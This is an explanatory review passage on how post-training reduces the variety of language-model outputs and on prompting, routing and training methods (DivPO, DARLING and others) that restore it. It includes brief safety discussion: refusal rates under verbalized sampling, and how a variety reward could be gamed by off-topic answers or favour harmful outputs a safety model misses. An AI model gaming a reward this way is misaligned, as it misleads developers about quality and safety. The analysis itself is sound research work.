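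In creative writing, verbalized sampling made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as asking for one answer at a time. The table shows results for continuing a poem with the standard version of verbalized sampling. Variety is the average distance between embeddings, as a percentage, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded quality out of 100.

| Model | Variety: one answer | Variety: plain list | Variety: with probabilities | Quality: one answer | Quality: plain list | Quality: with probabilities |
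|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 68.6 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.2 | 21.4 | 22.4 | 61.4 | 60.6 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 22.2 | 28.2 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 13.2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4 | 24.2 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 41.5 | 41.5 |

For four of these five models, the plain list produced more than half of the gain, and for o3 it did slightly better than the version with probabilities. GPT-4.1 improved only with the probabilities. Quality held up in three of the models but fell by about 5 points in GPT-4.1 and 7 in Llama. Zhang and colleagues also tried having the model reason first or give its answers over several turns. The version with several turns brought GPT-4.1's quality back up to 69.6, with a variety of 16.2.

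People noticed the difference too. Zhang and colleagues had 30 raters per task score pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer | Plain list | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list was nearly enough to restore variety in jokes but did almost nothing for story plots. Each figure comes from only 30 pairs written by a single model, so the difference between tasks may partly reflect differences between the models.

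Some of the variety arises within each list, because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers per prompt, in six lists of five. If all six lists had contained the same five poems, the average distance between answers would still have been 83 percent of the average for 30 different poems. A high score is therefore possible even when there is a good deal of repetition between lists. A user who wants five ideas would not mind this, but thousands of users who each take one poem could still end up with the same few.

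### How much variety returned, and the safety check

Zhang and colleagues also tested verbalized sampling for poems on the published checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B. The base model's variety was 45.4 percent. When they asked for one poem at a time, variety fell to 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO, which is 23.8 percent of the base model's level. With verbalized sampling, variety stayed around 30 percent through all the stages, and after DPO it was 66.8 percent of the base model's level.

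This is the strongest evidence that a post-trained model can still write much of what its default answers leave out, although it comes from one model family and one task.

Asking for unusual answers could weaken a model's refusals, so Zhang and colleagues sent six models 353 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|
| One answer | 98.2% |
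| Plain list | 97.2% |
| Verbalized sampling, standard | 97.5% |
| Verbalized sampling, over several turns | 97.9% |

Moving from one answer to the standard version of verbalized sampling lowers the refusal rate by about three prompts out of 353. This drop is smaller than the spread between models, so it may be chance. The refusals also became more varied, with some explaining the danger and others only declining. These results make it unlikely that verbalized sampling breaks safety training by accident, but they are weak evidence about what happens when an attacker combines it with other tricks. A list of answers also gives an attacker several chances per request.

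Accuracy also changed little. On 300 factual questions, the answer the model rated most likely was correct 33 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for direct answers. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state, 100 samples covered 67 percent of the possible answers, up from 10 percent, while the share of samples that were correct fell from 100 to 96 percent. A plain list already covered 64 percent of the possible answers.

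The probabilities mattered more when the aim was to imitate a population. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being asked to donate to charity, then compared the donations with those from real conversations. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. The average gap was 0.39 with single answers, 0.29 with plain lists and 0.20 with verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling therefore gave a more realistic spread of donations, but the error in predicting the donation in each conversation hardly changed.

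Varied output can also make better training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models each write 1,000 mathematics problems, then trained three smaller models on those problems. The smaller models averaged 32.8 percent on mathematics tests before this training. Their average fell to 30.6 percent after training on problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3 percent with problems requested as plain lists and to 36.1 percent with problems from verbalized sampling.

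### Whether the probabilities are needed

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared a prompt asking for every answer the model could think of with one that also asked for probabilities, and found little benefit from the probabilities. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides the sum by the highest total possible for that number of answers. These are the results after 50 answers to open-ended questions, as a percentage of the best score that 200 answers could reach.

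| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| List all answers with probabilities | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| List instruction in the system prompt | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues' wording in the system prompt | 9.1 | 7.3 |

Adding probabilities made the results worse when the request was in the user's prompt and made almost no difference when it was in the system prompt. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, adding probabilities raised Llama's coverage from 72 to 79 percent with the system prompt, but GPT-4o hardly changed.

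The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and colleagues limited each list to five answers, while Liu and colleagues let the model continue for as long as it could, so a plain list had more room to become varied. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from the method, and Liu and colleagues tested it on a small model and an older one. The measures differ too. Average distance can rise when answers are further apart, while diversity coverage rises only when there are more distinct answers or better ones. Both studies support asking for several answers. Asking for probabilities as well seems to help with some models and tasks, especially when the spread of answers has to match that of real people.

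Liu and colleagues found that the answers in a long list became worse on average as the list went on. On everyday requests from chatbot users, asking for full lists instead of single answers raised the number of distinct answers a randomly chosen model gave in 50 tries from 13.7 to 27.8, but lowered their average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. On a second set of questions, answers in lists were about a third as long as single answers. Someone who wants one finished story may do better to ask for a list of short premises and then have the model write up the best one.

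### Rewording the request

A user can also ask for a single, less obvious answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]" with 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to work out which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach.

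All five rewordings made the answers' embeddings more varied. With the poet prompt, the number of independent directions in which a single model's answers varied rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The most effective prompt also gave the shortest answers, so length does not explain the gain. The rewordings were less successful at moving different models' average answers apart, and by one of the three measures the averages did not move apart at all.

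The effect on ideas is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model sort the metaphors by their main idea. Among those it could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent under the two strongest prompts. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share it could not classify also roughly doubled, from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality, so we can't tell whether those answers were the most original ones or were muddled.

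A company could use such prompts without involving its users, by putting the instruction in the system prompt or rewriting the user's request. It could also generate five answers and show only one. This takes more computation, and the company would need a way to recognize requests where variety is useless, such as a question about a train time.

### Sending each request to a different model

If one model gives repetitive answers, the software can send some requests to another. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per request from each of 18 open models and found that different models did best on different requests. They then trained a small network, called a router, to predict the best model from the request alone.

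| Choice of model | Diversity coverage on new requests |
|---|---|
| At random | 18.1% |
| Best single model for every request | 23.8% |
| Chosen by the router | 26.3% |
| Two models chosen by the router | 26.7% |
| Best model for each request, known in advance | 33.0% |

The router gained 2.5 points, about a quarter of the possible improvement. On a different set of questions, the version that scored best here did not beat a single model by a statistically significant margin, though a simpler version did. Answering also took two to three times as long, mainly because the router often sent questions to larger models.

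The best single model was the smallest OLMo 2, with a billion parameters, which gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50 with an average quality of 2.9 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower overall (20.8 percent), with 24.2 distinct answers, although its answers averaged 5.0 for quality. Diversity coverage can therefore favour many mediocre ideas over fewer good ones, which might suit a brainstorm but not a reader who wants a good story. Routing raised the average quality of distinct answers from the small model's 2.9 to 3.5.

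Liu and colleagues did not test safety. A product that routes requests among models would need every model in its pool to refuse dangerous requests, or a separate filter in front of them all.

### Whether prompting can undo what training did

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 measurements that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompting can restore much of the lost variety. The two groups tested different things, so their conclusions don't necessarily conflict.

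Karouzos and colleagues made only one such change, having the reasoning models skip their written reasoning. This had a small effect on most tasks, but they did not request lists, ask for unusual answers or reword the prompts, so other ways of using a model could still have a larger effect.

The two studies found fairly similar losses of variety in default answers. Single poems from Tülu 3 kept about a quarter of the base model's variety, and answers from the finished Olmo 3 models kept a little over a third. The studies used different tasks and embedding models, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Post-training evidently changes what a model writes by default, but the model can still give other answers when asked differently.

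Prompting may not be able to recover all the lost variety. The Tülu poems still lacked a third of the base model's variety, and nobody has established whether the missing poems were good or bad. Dierking and colleagues also found that one-sided training can eventually stop a model from following instructions to take the other side, and such a model might not respond to verbalized sampling either. Running verbalized sampling on the Olmo 3 checkpoints, with Karouzos and colleagues' tasks and measures, would directly test their claim.

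### Diverse Preference Optimization

A developer who wants varied answers to ordinary requests has to change the training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a simple method, DivPO, in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. It keeps the usual DPO loss but changes which answers go into each training pair.

For each prompt, the model writes a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. The developer sets thresholds that separate a good group from a poor one. The method takes the rarest answer in the good group as the preferred one and the most common answer in the poor group as the rejected one. Rarity can mean a low probability under the model, unusual words, or a language model's judgement of which answer differs most from the others.

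Suppose a model writes 16 stories, and the developer counts those with a reward of at least 0.7 as good and those with a reward of at most 0.4 as poor.

| Premise | Reward | Times in the pool | Ordinary pair | DivPO pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost in a lighthouse | 0.9 | 7 | Preferred | |
| Feud between beekeepers | 0.7 | 2 | | |
| Forger's last job | 0.8 | 1 | | Preferred |
| Lost dog comes home | 0.3 | 5 | | Rejected |
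| Unconnected sentences | 0.1 | 1 | Rejected | |

A common way to build preference pairs is to prefer the highest-scoring answer and reject the lowest, which here would make the lighthouse story even more common. DivPO instead trains the model toward the forger story and away from the lost dog story. The unconnected sentences are as rare as the forger story, but their reward is too low for them to be preferred.

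DivPO never uses the lighthouse story as the rejected answer, because the story is good. The story becomes less common only as other good stories gain probability. This pair also does not discourage the unconnected sentences, because they are too rare to be the most common poor answer.

Lanchantin and colleagues reported that DivPO made the attributes of invented people 45.6 percent more varied and stories 74.6 percent more varied, with win rates similar to those of standard training. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Similar win rates are evidence about average quality, but they would not show whether a few of the rarer answers had become much worse.

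### Building variety into the loss, the reward or the examples

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep the ordinary preference pairs but give some of them more weight. They multiply each pair's loss by a weight based on the preferred answer's deviation, which is how much it differs from the other answers to the same prompt. An unusual story that readers liked therefore influences the model more than a conventional one they liked equally. Unlike DivPO, this method can work with an existing collection of human stories, and conventional pairs still contribute to training.

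*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a reinforcement learning method that multiplies each answer's quality reward by a variety score. The model generates a group of answers to one prompt, and a trained classifier identifies which of them mean the same thing. An answer's variety score depends on how many of the others differ from it in meaning, so rephrasing a common idea does not raise the score.

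| Method | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Stories 74.6% more varied | Win rates similar to standard training |
| Deviation-weighted DPO | Best model, with 8 billion parameters, about as varied as a collection of human writing | Small loss; similar to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 |
| DARLING | More novel answers than training on quality alone | Higher than training on quality alone |

Each method's developers reported their own results, using different prompts and measures, so the table does not show which method works best. DARLING's result is the most surprising because it suggests that variety and quality need not conflict. Li and colleagues explain that rewarding variety makes the model explore more during training and so find better answers. They also found that the trained models solved more competition mathematics problems, both on the first attempt and within several attempts.

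Another approach, *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), uses no reward for variety. The researchers collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including people's differing opinions and draws from numerical distributions. The model receives a description of a task or some sample answers and learns to predict further ones. Because the right answer varies between examples, the model predicts best when its probabilities match the distribution of answers in the data. This resembles fine-tuning on survey answers, but it covers so many tasks that the model can learn to match a new distribution from a few examples. The tuned models covered more of the valid answers than ordinary instruction-tuned models, and they often followed examples better than the base models did. Liu and colleagues note that the evaluation of open-ended answers relied on costly human ratings,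 with only four outputs per prompt.

Spectrum Tuning suits a developer who knows which distribution the model should match. DivPO and DARLING suit creative work, where no such distribution exists and the developer mainly wants more good ideas.

### How a reward for variety can produce nonsense

A reward for difference alone would encourage irrelevant answers, because the easiest way to differ from fifteen love stories is to write about an unrelated subject, such as tax law. Adding a quality score to the difference score may not prevent this. The table compares adding the two scores with multiplying them for three hypothetical answers.

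| Answer to a request for a love story | Quality | Variety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good but conventional | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Good and unusual | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.72 |
| A paragraph about tax law | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

Adding the scores and multiplying them both rank the good, unusual story first. But adding also ranks the paragraph about tax law above a good conventional story, so a model that had not yet learned to write unusual stories well could increase its reward by going off topic. Multiplying ranks the paragraph last. DivPO's threshold also excludes it, because a reward below the threshold disqualifies a response however rare it is.

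Such gates work only as well as the quality score they rely on. Suppose one answer in a hundred is a strange text that the reward model mistakenly rates as good. A pool of 16 answers then has a 15 percent chance of containing at least one. DivPO would often choose it, because it is also likely to be the rarest of the supposedly good answers. A 1 percent error rate in the pool could become as much as 15 percent among the preferred answers. MARA's bonus for unusual good answers has the same weakness. Larger pools make the problem worse, so a developer should have people check the chosen answers rather than a random sample of the pool.

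The gate can cover safety too. OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. A developer could multiply that product by a variety score, so that a dangerous answer would score zero however original it was. Errors would again matter, because training would favor unusual answers, including harmful ones that the safety model failed to recognize. The main published results for DivPO, deviation-weighted DPO, DARLING and Spectrum Tuning concern variety, quality and fit to a distribution, so they do not establish whether the trained models refuse dangerous requests as reliably as before. A developer could reduce the risk by using the variety term only on harmless open-ended prompts, then repeating the usual safety tests.

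### Use in released models

No major developer appears to have reported using any of these training methods in a released chatbot. Researchers at Meta helped develop DivPO and DARLING, but that does not show that Meta's products use them. Olmo 3's developers documented its post-training in unusual detail, and as Karouzos and colleagues describe it, no step rewards variety. Stability AI said it had deliberately kept Stable Diffusion 3.5 varied, but it did not name a method like these.

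Companies may have commercial reasons for neglecting variety. Raters and leaderboards usually judge one answer at a time, so a model doesn't score higher for giving different users different answers. To notice a loss of variety, a company would also need to measure it on the same prompts before and after each stage of training, as Karouzos and colleagues did.
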